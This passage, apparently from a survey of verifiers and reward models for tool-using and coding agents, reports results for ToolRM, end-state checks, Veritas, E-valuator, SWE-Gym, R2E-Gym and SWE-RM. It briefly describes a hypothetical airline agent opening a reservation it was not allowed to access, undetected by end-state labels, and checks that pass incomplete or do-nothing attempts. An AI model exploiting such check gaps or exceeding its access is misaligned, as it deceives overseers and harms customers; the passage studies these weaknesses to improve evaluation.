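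On the single-turn tasks in BFCL, using ToolRM-14B to select Qwen3-1.7B's answers reduced errors from 742 to 573. Wrong parameter values fell from 321 to 231, wrong function names from 62 to 39 and malformed output from 86 to 34. However, calls to a function when none was suitable rose from 185 to 210, and Agarwal and colleagues infer that ToolRM tends to favour making a call. The training data may explain this, since making no call was the right response in only 10,000 of the 180,000 examples. FC-RewardBench would not have revealed the problem, because its list of errors omits calls that the model should not have made at all.

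ToolRM can only score a call once the policy has finished writing it. *ToolPRM* (2026) describes a process reward model that works inside the call, scoring the choice of function and then each argument as the policy fills it in. The system can then drop a call with the wrong function name before the policy writes the arguments. *ToolPRM* reports that such a verifier predicts errors more accurately than outcome reward models. It also finds that the search should try many continuations but keep few, because a mistake early in a structured call can't be repaired later.

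Using ToolRM-14B to select half of a Llama model's training examples gave the model a small advantage, mainly by reducing the harm from fine-tuning. On the easier part of API-Bank, the model scored 67.9% before any fine-tuning, 57.4% after training on all the examples and 63.7% after training on the selected half. Every fine-tuned version improved most on Seal-Tools, from 37.6% to about 73%, and the training examples included data from Seal-Tools. Training on a random half produced the same improvement, so little of it is due to the verifier.

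### Why better calls did not always complete more tasks

BFCL also has multi-turn tasks, in which the user makes several requests and the model may need many calls. It scores these tasks by the state of the simulated system after the calls and by the responses the calls return, rather than by matching each call with a reference. Selecting among 32 candidates gave mixed results on these tasks, as the table shows for ToolRM-14B. The table's single-turn figures are for the tasks BFCL labels "Live".

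| Policy | Single-turn, one answer | Single-turn, ToolRM | Multi-turn, one answer | Multi-turn, ToolRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 80.0% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 83.6% | 17.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1% | 83.0% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 83.6% | 33.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 84.2% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 54.8% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 34.3% |
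| xLAM-2-3B | 63.0% | 65.5% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 67.8% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 75.4% | 77.4% | 65.3% | 63.3% |

Selection improved every policy on single-turn tasks. On multi-turn tasks, it improved all five Qwen3 models but made all four xLAM-2 models worse. With the 7-billion-parameter ToolRM, six of the nine policies got worse. These losses don't show in the overall BFCL score, which rose from 71.1% to 72.5% for Llama-xLAM-2-8B because its single-turn gains outweighed its multi-turn loss.

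Small changes in the accuracy of single calls can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task requires ten calls, all correct, and errors are independent. A policy that gets 96% of calls right completes 66% of such tasks. If selection lowers its per-call accuracy to 95%, it completes 60%, so losing one point per call is enough to produce a drop about as large as that of Llama-xLAM-2-8B. For a policy near the level of Qwen3-8B, raising per-call accuracy from 87.5% to 89% increases the share of completed tasks from 26% to 31%.

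The arithmetic doesn't explain why selection would make an xLAM-2 model's calls worse when it improved them on single-turn tasks. Agarwal and colleagues do not investigate this, but their method suggests two possible reasons. First, ToolRM learned about longer dialogues from recorded conversations in which the earlier calls were presumably correct. In a real task, the policy may already have made a mistake, and the best next call is then one that repairs it, which no reference contains. Second, several good routes may lead to the same final state. For example, a policy might look up a flight before changing it, while the reference changes it directly. If ToolRM scores the direct call higher at one step and the lookup higher at another, the system mixes two plans that would each have worked alone.

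ToolRM's bias toward making calls could also hurt results, since a multi-turn task often requires the model to stop calling functions and ask the user a question. The policies that lost the most were already good at these tasks. To get 32 different candidates, the system has to sample from the policy with some randomness, whereas the single answer used for comparison always takes the most probable next word. With a strong policy, a verifier has to be very accurate just to make up for the lower quality of the random samples.

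Qwen3's results show that scoring one call at a time can help with longer tasks. It doesn't do so reliably, and a verifier's accuracy on single calls poorly predicts when it will. Agarwal and colleagues propose that future verifiers account for the state of the tools and combine outcome scores with step scores. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* points out that when only the end of the task is scored, a correct call may lose credit because the final answer is wrong.

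### A different call may also be correct

All these labels depend on a match with a reference call. In the training data, Agarwal and colleagues treated every call that deviated from the reference as wrong. But more than one call can often satisfy a user's request. A policy may write "New York, NY" where the reference has "New York", or spell out a default value that the reference omits. The 78 pairs in FC-RewardBench with a missing optional parameter have the most doubtful labels. Omitting the parameter is a mistake if the user asked for something it controls, but otherwise the call may be correct.

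The paper doesn't estimate how many of the calls labeled incorrect are actually valid. The share probably depends on which models made the calls. Suppose 4% of any model's calls are valid but differ from the reference. If a weak model also makes real mistakes in 50% of its calls, 54% fail to match, and about 7% of those are valid. If a strong model makes real mistakes in 6% of its calls, 10% fail to match, and 40% of those are valid. Calls from weak models therefore give cleaner labels, but the mistakes in them are easier to spot. Developers need calls from stronger models to train a verifier on subtle mistakes, but a larger share of the calls labeled incorrect will then be valid.

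The benchmarks can hide this damage. On the five benchmarks outside BFCL, Agarwal and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its function names and arguments match the reference exactly. A verifier that has learned to prefer the usual way of writing a reference call would therefore raise scores on these benchmarks even when the calls it rejected were just as good. The effect is probably limited, because different people with different habits wrote the benchmarks, and the drop in wrong function names can hardly be a matter of style.

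*ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test for verifiers that score the steps of tool-using agents, uses several language models to check its labels and reduce noise. The labels therefore depend partly on those models' judgement, as they did with graduate-level mathematics.

### Another verifier called ToolRM

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, use the name ToolRM for a different verifier, which also learns from comparisons with reference calls. They object that FC-RewardBench covers only single-turn tasks and that strong verifiers recognise its wrong calls too easily, so they built a harder benchmark. Their training data also use graded scores instead of IBM's labels of right or wrong.

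ToolRM's developers cut conversations from seven public datasets after each assistant message, so that each piece contains the conversation up to that message and the message itself as a reference response. Five models of varying ability, including Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote their own responses. A response scores 0 if it contains the wrong number of calls or repeats a call. Otherwise, a program matches each reference call with the most similar call to the same function, then divides the number of identical arguments by the number of distinct argument names across the two calls. The response's score is the average over the reference calls. In the diabetes example, the call with a height of 68 gets two of three arguments right and scores 0.67. A call with all three right and a harmless fourth argument would score 0.75.

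The graded score only partly solves the problem of valid alternatives, since a call with the harmless fourth argument still loses a quarter of the score. It also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. An agent that books the right flight for the wrong day may get most of the arguments right. To remove some faulty references, Li and colleagues discard an example if none of the five models produces a response that scores 1, on the grounds that the conversation or the reference is probably at fault. This also discards tasks that are simply too hard, and it leaves valid alternatives marked down when at least one model matches the reference.

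ToolRM formed pairs of remaining responses whose scores differed and chose 30,000 of these pairs, favouring calls with many arguments and balancing the sources and the size of the score difference. The better response in a pair may still contain mistakes, just fewer than the other.

IBM's ToolRM returns a number, whereas Li and colleagues' verifier is a language model that reads two responses, discusses them in writing and names the better one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the response with the higher score. They had earlier trained a model to predict the score of a single response, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls.

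Their benchmark has 2,983 pairs from BFCL and includes multi-turn tasks and wrong responses from seven strong models. The overall figures below weight each type of task by its number of pairs.

| Verifier | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general reward model | 71.2% | 61.2% |
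| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained by Li and colleagues | 71.9% | 52.1% |

The prompted and trained language models had to choose correctly twice, with the responses in either order, so independent guesses would succeed only 25% of the time. A reward model that scores each response separately would reach 50% by guessing. The training clearly worked, since it added 14.3 points to the same model's score. But the general reward model came within a point of the trained model overall and did better on multi-turn pairs, although its training data consisted of dialogue, code and mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues did not include this reward model in their comparison, and its results weaken their case that general reward models are unsuited to function calls.

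Prompted judges also look better on FC-RewardBench than on the pairs of Li and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 was among the judges that exceeded 80% on FC-RewardBench, while a version of the same model reached 61.5% on the pairs and 37.2% on the multi-turn ones. Part of the gap comes from the stricter rule about order, so it isn't an exact measure of how much harder the pairs are.

The training made less difference in use. When Li and colleagues' verifier chose among 16 responses on ACEBench, another test of function calling, accuracy was 1.3 points higher than when the same model chose without their training, and 3.2 points higher than with a single response. The verifier's critiques raised a policy's accuracy by 11.4 points when the policy used them to revise its calls, but the untrained model's critiques raised it by 9.4 points. The trained verifier's critiques were much shorter, though, averaging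 1,111 tokens instead of 3,211.

In the version published at a conference in 2026, *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling*, the largest gain from training rises to 17.9 points. This version also adds verifiers that return a number and reports that the verifiers can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which Agarwal and colleagues did not test.

Reinforcement learning does not require a learned verifier when every training task has a reference call. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains policies with a reward that checks whether a call has the right format and is functionally correct. A learned verifier is useful for requests without a reference call, which include nearly everything users ask of an agent after its release.

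## Multi-step tool use, where the label comes from the final state

End-state labelling checks what an agent's tool calls changed instead of the calls themselves. A customer who asks an airline to change a booking, for example, cares about the resulting booking and little about the order of the calls. A program first loads a saved copy of the database or files so that every attempt starts from the same state. When the agent has finished, the program reads the final state and applies one of two tests. It can compare the state with the one that a correct attempt left, ignoring details such as timestamps. Or it can run a list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the customer now has a seat on Friday, and give a label of 1 only if all pass. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests.

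Comparing the full final state with the expected one catches changes nobody asked for, such as cancelling a second booking, but it works only if there is a single correct final state. Separate checks can allow several good results, but they miss any damage their writer didn't think of.

### Three routes to the same booking

Suppose a customer wants to add a bag and move her trip to Friday, on the same flight as her sister. She says the flight leaves Boston around noon. The airline's rules let an agent open only the reservations of the customer it is serving.

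| Agent | Calls, in order | End-state label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Open her reservation, search Friday's flights, change the flight, add a bag | 1 |
| B | Open her reservation, add a bag, search Friday's flights, change the flight | 1 |
| C | Open her reservation, open her sister's reservation, change the flight, add a bag | 1 |

All three agents left the same booking in the database. A and B both did the job properly, but a program that compared B's calls one by one with A's would mark B wrong at the second call. ToolRM's labels depend on reference calls in the same way. Agent C broke the rules by opening a reservation to find the flight number. Opening a reservation doesn't change it, so the breach doesn't show in the final booking.

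A procedural step appears in the final state if the system records it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a banking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the agent must log that it has verified the customer's identity. They deleted only the logging call and its result from a successful run. The customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation, but the database held no record of the verification, and the benchmark's check rejected the run. An airline that logged every reservation an agent opened could catch agent C in the same way.

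Without such a log, a program has to examine the trajectory too. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about calls in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation". The trajectory's score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. A program can also apply some rules before a call runs, which could stop agent C from opening the sister's reservation. It can't do this with a rule that something must eventually happen, because the agent may still comply later.

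Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as half of the reward when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 300 small tasks. On held-out task patterns, the model's accuracy rose by 38 points and its compliance by 17.5. However, the tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, and a program derived the rules, including the order of calls, from one reference sequence. Under such rules, agent B would lose points as well as agent C, so telling them apart requires rules based on what the airline forbids.

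### Trying other actions from a saved state

An end-state label covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify the action that decided the outcome. In a simulated system, developers can find that action by returning to an earlier step and trying a different one. Yuan and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model. They first fine-tuned it on 30,395 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some came from existing simulators and the rest from 191 automatically generated domains, such as healthcare and retail, with their own rules and checks. If a task's goal already held at the start, the researchers had the task rewritten so that an agent couldn't succeed by doing nothing.

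They then used the generated domains to compare actions:

1. The fine-tuned policy attempts a task once, always choosing the most probable next word. The program saves the state before up to ten of its decisions.
2. At each of these points, the program restores the state and the policy samples two alternative actions.
3. The policy continues from each alternative to the end, again choosing the most probable next word.
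4. The end-state check labels each completed attempt 1 or 0.
5. If one action led to success and another to failure, the two actions form a pair. Each point supplies at most one pair.

Each task requires at most 21 complete attempts, one original and two for each of ten saved points. The process produced 1,150 pairs, which the researchers used to train the policy with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes the successful action more probable and the failed one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the policy. It does not require a learned verifier, but the same data could train a verifier that learns from pairs, such as ToolRM.

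These labels avoid two weaknesses of reference calls. An unusual call counts as good if it leads to success, and the saved states can include the policy's own earlier mistakes. But the label also depends on what the policy does next. If the right action is to look up the refund rules and the policy then misreads them, that action can score lower than a worse one that happened to work.

| Benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | After training on pairs |
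|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail and telecom | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas, tasks on varied tool servers | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on successful trajectories. Training on the pairs added few solved tasks: 7 of 114 in retail, none in telecom, a net 17 of 800 in BFCL, and 3 of 89 in MCP-Atlas. Of the 17 in BFCL, 16 came from the category in which the user leaves out a parameter the agent needs. With only 1,150 pairs, even a small gain would have taken little data. But Yuan and colleagues don't compare their pairs with pairs labelled in another way, so we can't tell from the results how much the outcome labels themselves contributed.

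### A correct call before a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning on final outcomes has a related problem. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* illustrates it with a question about the paternal grandfather of a French nobleman, Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The model sensibly searches for the nobleman's father first, but then stops and gives the father's name as the answer.

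The answer is wrong, so training makes the whole attempt less likely, including the good search. Suppose four attempts all begin with this search, and only one finds the grandfather. GRPO's weights for the four attempts add up to zero, so the model learns nothing about whether the search was useful. If the search also appears in many attempts that fail for other reasons, the model learns to avoid it.

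The Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) is a process reward model that scores each call separately. It reads the call's result before scoring it, which IBM's ToolRM can't do. Its labels come from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which answered questions from two public datasets with a search tool, then reread each trajectory and judged whether each call contributed to the task and whether its parameters were reasonable. A call got a label of 1 only if it met both criteria. The researchers trained the TRM on 10,000 of these trajectories.

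This takes much less computation than restoring a state and trying alternatives, and it works with tools whose state can't be restored. But the labels are a model's ratings of its own calls. If DeepSeek-R1 tends to make unnecessary searches and rate them as useful, the TRM will learn to reward them.

The policy received a small reward for each call, plus one for a correct final answer. When a simple version of this was used with GRPO, the policy learned to make fewer calls because that avoided low scores. The researchers prevented this by comparing first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second, and so on. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, using GRPO and an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

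| Policy and algorithm | Reward for final answer only | With TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 37.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 46.9% | 48.6% |

The gains are only one to two points, but they are unlikely to be chance, because accuracy rose in 26 of the 28 combinations of policy, algorithm and dataset. Switching from PPO to GRPO made a much larger difference, about nine points. The final answers in these experiments were checked against reference answers, as in mathematics, so the results don't show whether call scores help when success depends on the state of a database.

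### Stopping a failing attempt early

Developers can also use step scores to abandon an attempt that is going badly, but a false alarm stops an attempt that would have succeeded. Checking after every step makes a false alarm more likely. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good attempts and the errors are independent, ten checks stop about 40% of them.

Even when a verifier is calibrated, stopping low-scoring attempts can discard many successes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, shown here with 100,000 attempts. The verifier scores 99,000 of them at 0.005, and 495 of these succeed. It scores the other 1,000 at 0.5, and 500 of these succeed. The scores match the success rates exactly, yet a rule that stops every attempt scoring below 0.01 loses 495 of the 995 successes, or about half.

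E-valuator takes the scores of any verifier and sets a stopping rule with a limit on false alarms. After each step t, it estimates the ratio

M_t = P(scores so far | the attempt fails) ÷ P(scores so far | the attempt succeeds)

A ratio of 6 means that such a series of scores is six times as likely in a failing attempt as in a successful one. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns this ratio from attempts with known outcomes. The method then takes a separate set of successful attempts, records the highest ratio each one reached at any step, and sets the threshold near the top of these values. Using each attempt's highest ratio makes the limit cover all the checks together, however many steps an attempt takes.

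The limit has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled attempts, the rule stops at most a share α of successful attempts. This requires at least

n = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

successful attempts for setting the threshold. For an overall limit of 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues use α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, which gives 49 successes. A limit of 5% needs 116. With fewer, the method never stops anything. An agent that succeeds at one task in five would need about 245 labelled attempts to supply 49 successes, plus more to estimate the ratio. The labels only need to record whether the final result was correct, and a few hundred were enough in the experiments.

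On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the researchers set the limit at 40%. E-valuator stopped 78% of failing attempts and 31% of successful ones. A rule that used the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of failures but also 60% of successes. The savings in computation were less impressive. On the MATH problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, but skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%.

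The guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble the labelled ones. Success is also defined by the labels, so a faulty end-state check would make the guarantee less meaningful. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering, where abandoning an attempt has no side effects. But stopping an airline agent halfway could leave a customer with a cancelled booking and no replacement.

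### Who writes the checks

Every task with an end-state label needs a reference state or a list of checks, and the task description rarely states everything the label should cover. A customer who asks for a refund doesn't mention that the agent must ask for confirmation first, because that requirement is in the company's policy. People usually write the checks by hand, which is slow.

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to generate checks automatically. It gives a coding agent the task and the initial state, but no solution and no attempts to look at, and the agent writes a program that will judge attempts later. Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent, OpenCode:

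- a list of the evidence that the program will receive, with the rule that the database overrides the conversation where both bear on a requirement, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so;
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations;
- nine principles for writing checks, including that a correct attempt must pass even if it looks different from the expected one.

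The library made a difference in one task, where a customer asked to use all her free baggage allowance. Claude Code, another coding agent, wrote a check that required zero bags, which rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the three additions, Claude Code found a rule that linked the allowance to membership, and its new check accepted the booking.

The researchers measured agreement with the benchmarks' own verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the generated check and the official one each pass 40% of attempts, they would agree on 52% of attempts by chance. Agreement on 90% would then give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.79. A missing verdict counts as an error. All the coding agents in the table used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

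| Benchmark | OpenCode alone | Best of seven coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science, research tasks | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas does much better than OpenCode on τ²-bench, but its lead over the best competitor may be due to chance, because two runs of one coding agent on that benchmark differed by 0.08. With a different language model, GPT-5.6-sol, Veritas did worse than OpenAI's own coding agent on the three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

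The generated checks were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Using these checks as a reward would punish a policy for many correct attempts.

The benchmarks' official checks tended to err in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues audited the checks by running them on attempts whose correctness they knew. They removed a step or changed a value in reference solutions to create attempts that should fail, and on some benchmarks they also added harmless steps to create attempts that should still pass.

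| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defects confirmed by running an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 accept an attempt with a missing step or wrong value; in 24 others, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE, software tasks | 106 | 36 accept an incomplete code change |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on an identical answer; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
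| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 6 accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 accept a faulty result |

The counts are minimums, since an audit only finds the defects that its attempts expose. The defects also have different causes. MCP-Atlas uses a language model to judge answers, and its verdicts are unstable. If 72 of 500 verdicts change on a second reading, about 13 of 89 would change at the same rate, so the three extra tasks Yuan and colleagues gained on this benchmark could easily be noise.

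In 24 of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, as when an agent should refuse a forbidden request. End-state labels can't distinguish an agent that explained the rules to the customer from one that never replied, because the final state is the same. A check on the agent's messages could distinguish them, but 23 of the 24 tasks have none.

On the 33 tasks with incomplete checks, the official program caught only 53% of the faulty attempts on average. Because the program misses the same omission every time, a verifier trained on its labels would learn to treat the omitted step as optional.

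## SWE-Gym and SWE-RM, which learn from unit-test results

Programmers already write tests for their own projects, so researchers who need success labels for software repair can reuse those tests instead of writing new ones. SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, is a set of 2,438 repair tasks that its developers used to train agents and a learned verifier. SWE-RM, released in December 2025, is a learned verifier trained on nearly 40 times as many attempts as SWE-Gym's verifier. Both verifiers learned from labels that record only whether an attempt passed the tests.

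### From a bug report to a labelled task

Open-source projects mostly keep their code in repositories on GitHub, where users report problems as issues and programmers propose changes as pull requests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into labelled tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then automatically ran the tests on the code before and after the human fix and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

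Suppose a calendar library crashes when someone enters 29 February. The programmer who repaired it also added a test for that date.

| Test | Old code | With the human fix | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 29 February (new) | Fails | Passes | Whether the bug is gone |
| Accepts 28 February | Passes | Passes | Whether existing behaviour survives |
| Downloads a list of holidays | Fails | Fails | Nothing, since the fix doesn't affect it |

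The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, but not the new test. A program then applies the agent's patch (the lines it changed) to the old code and runs the first two tests. If both pass, the attempt is labeled 1. The human fix passes these tests, so a correct patch can pass them, but other correct patches may fail and wrong ones may pass.

Each task has a median of 51 tests that check existing behaviour. Fewer tests cover the bug itself. Only 40% of the tasks have more than one test that failed before the fix and passed after it, so in the other 60%, checking whether the bug is gone depends on a single test.

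Later datasets have tightened the procedure. Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, so *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) repeats the runs and keeps only tasks with consistent results. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) runs the complete test suite on the old code, on the old code with the new tests, and on the code with both the new tests and the fix. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), human engineers removed tasks with vague issues or overly restrictive tests to produce SWE-bench Verified.

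Running old code is harder than finding it, because each version of a library needs matching versions of other software. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories but prepared working installations for only 11 of the repositories. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and produced the 2,438 tasks of SWE-Gym. The human work comes to about five minutes per task, which is little for a task that can be used to label any number of attempts. However, the range of tasks is narrow, since nearly a third come from one library, pandas.

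Researchers have since found ways to make tasks without a human bug report. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary recorded code changes. It has a language model write the missing issue from each change and its failing tests, and it generates tests where the programmers wrote none. This produced 8,135 tasks. Agents trained on 400 trajectories with artificial issues solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for agents trained on 400 trajectories with real issues. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), following an earlier dataset called SWE-smith, instead breaks working code. It keeps a change if at least one passing test now fails, and has a model describe the symptom as a user would.

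### Longer attempts, and code the verifier never sees

A mathematics solution is a page of text, but a software trajectory also contains searches, edits and the output of every command. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six kinds of task and compared how often the agents used tools. Mathematics tasks typically took one to four interactions, while a single label of 1 or 0 for a software engineering task could cover more than 100.

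In Pan and colleagues' collection, successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40 messages and about 18,600 tokens. A year later, Shum and colleagues used much longer attempts to test the effect of length, and only 12.5% of these fitted into 32,000 tokens.

Human fixes in SWE-bench change 33 lines on average, in repositories that average 438,000 lines. A patch's correctness may depend on a file the agent never opened, and a verifier that reads only the trajectory has no access to that file either. In GSM8K, the problem statement contains all the context needed to check a solution.

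### SWE-Gym's verifier

Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model as an agent, using 491 successful trajectories. The agent worked in OpenHands, an open-source program that gives a language model a command line and a file editor. Fine-tuning raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

SWE-Gym then fine-tuned another copy of the same model as an outcome reward model. It reads the issue, the agent's actions and the output of each command, and predicts whether the agent resolved the issue. It doesn't run code or see the hidden tests. The training set had 1,318 successful trajectories and an equal number of failures. Of the successful ones, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude and 875 from the fine-tuned agent.

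| Attempts per task | Attempt chosen by the verifier succeeds | At least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 37.8% |
| 16 | 32.0% | 42.8% |

With 16 attempts, a perfect verifier would have added 22.2 points to the success rate of a single attempt. The learned verifier added 11.4, about half of that. The remaining 10.8 points come from tasks where the agent had produced a patch that passed the tests, but the verifier chose one that failed.

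The mix of training data mattered a great deal for such a small set. In a comparison using a slightly weaker fine-tuning method, a verifier trained on both kinds of trajectory reached 27% with eight attempts. A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, hardly better than a single attempt.

Trajectory length may be one reason. At least a quarter of the failed attempts by GPT-4o and Claude ended within nine messages, while 95% of the successful ones took at least 19. A verifier could learn from these examples to reject short attempts without judging the code. That rule would help little in choosing among 16 attempts of normal length. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

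### R2E-Gym: adding tests to the learned score

A system choosing a patch can also write its own tests. Jain and colleagues compared such tests with a learned verifier and then combined the two. Their agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, and at least one of 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4% of them.

For the tests, they trained a second agent to explore the repository and write ten tests that should fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. A patch's score is the number of these tests it passes, but it gets no credit if it breaks more of the existing tests than competing patches do. For the learned verifier, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model in the same way as Pan and colleagues, but also showed it the final patch.

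Selecting patches with the generated tests alone yielded a correct patch on 43.7% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for the learned verifier alone. The tests often failed to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", Jain and colleagues' term for tests that pass an incorrect patch and fail a correct one.

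The learned verifier seemed to rely on the agent's account of its work. In one failed attempt that it rated successful, the model's attention was highest on the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had covered the edge cases. However, removing the agent's thoughts from the input lowered the success rate only from 42.8% to 41.4%, or seven tasks out of 500. Removing everything but the patch lowered it to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier relies on superficial clues, but a trajectory also contains the output of programs that the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence.

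The combined score of a patch is

combined score = tests passed + learned score, if the learned score is among the n highest

and the system ignores all other patches. Since the learned score lies between 0 and 1, it can break a tie between patches that pass the same number of tests, but it can't make up for a failed test. Suppose patches P and Q each pass seven tests and have learned scores of 0.81 and 0.62, while patch R passes nine tests but has a learned score of 0.10. With a shortlist of two, the system drops R and chooses P, by 7.81 to 7.62. Without the shortlist, R would win with 9.10, which would be a mistake if two of its nine passes came from toxic tests.

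The combination reached 51.0%, more than seven points above either method alone. The existing tests and the learned score together reached 47.4%, and the generated tests added the remaining 3.6 points. The shortlist added 1.2 points. Running the test-writing agent again was also more efficient than making more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3%.

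*SWE-World* (2026), whose own verifier predicts a test report, found that R2E-Gym's learned verifier gained little from more than about five attempts. Shum and colleagues set out to train a better verifier.

### The score and training data of SWE-RM

SWE-RM reads the full trajectory and the final patch, and then answers YES or NO to the question whether the agent resolved the issue. Like SWE-Gym's verifier, it turns the answer into a score. If l_y and l_n are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to YES and NO, the score is

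r = e^(l_y) ÷ (e^(l_y) + e^(l_n))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.54 and NO a probability of 0.36, the score is 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.6. The formula ignores the remaining 0.10, which the model gives to other words. Unlike ToolRM, SWE-RM learns from a correct YES or NO label for each attempt, so its score estimates that attempt's chance of success, and researchers can measure its calibration.

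The verifier writes a single word without reasoning first. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a later verifier that reasons before giving its verdict. After fine-tuning on written examples of this reasoning, it matched the test results on 52% of 5,846 trajectories, whereas accepting every attempt would have matched 68%. Its developers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that agreed with the tests.

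Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token. Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, Flash and Max, made over 400,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, another set of tasks from real repositories. The researchers dropped unfinished attempts and those with malformed tool calls, and kept about 100,000 from around 170 repositories.

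They also dropped every task on which no attempt had succeeded, because its tests might be unfair or its description incomplete. Li and colleagues cleaned their function calls in the same way. This filter removes the hardest tasks along with the faulty ones, and it can't catch tests that pass wrong patches. Shum and colleagues expect a large, varied training set to average out the noise in the labels, which is reasonable for random errors but not for consistent ones.

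Much of SWE-RM's advantage over earlier verifiers comes from the length of text it can read. The table shows its results when this length is limited, apparently on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of tasks with one attempt.

| Longest readable trajectory, in tokens | Trajectories that fit | Success when choosing among 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
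| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

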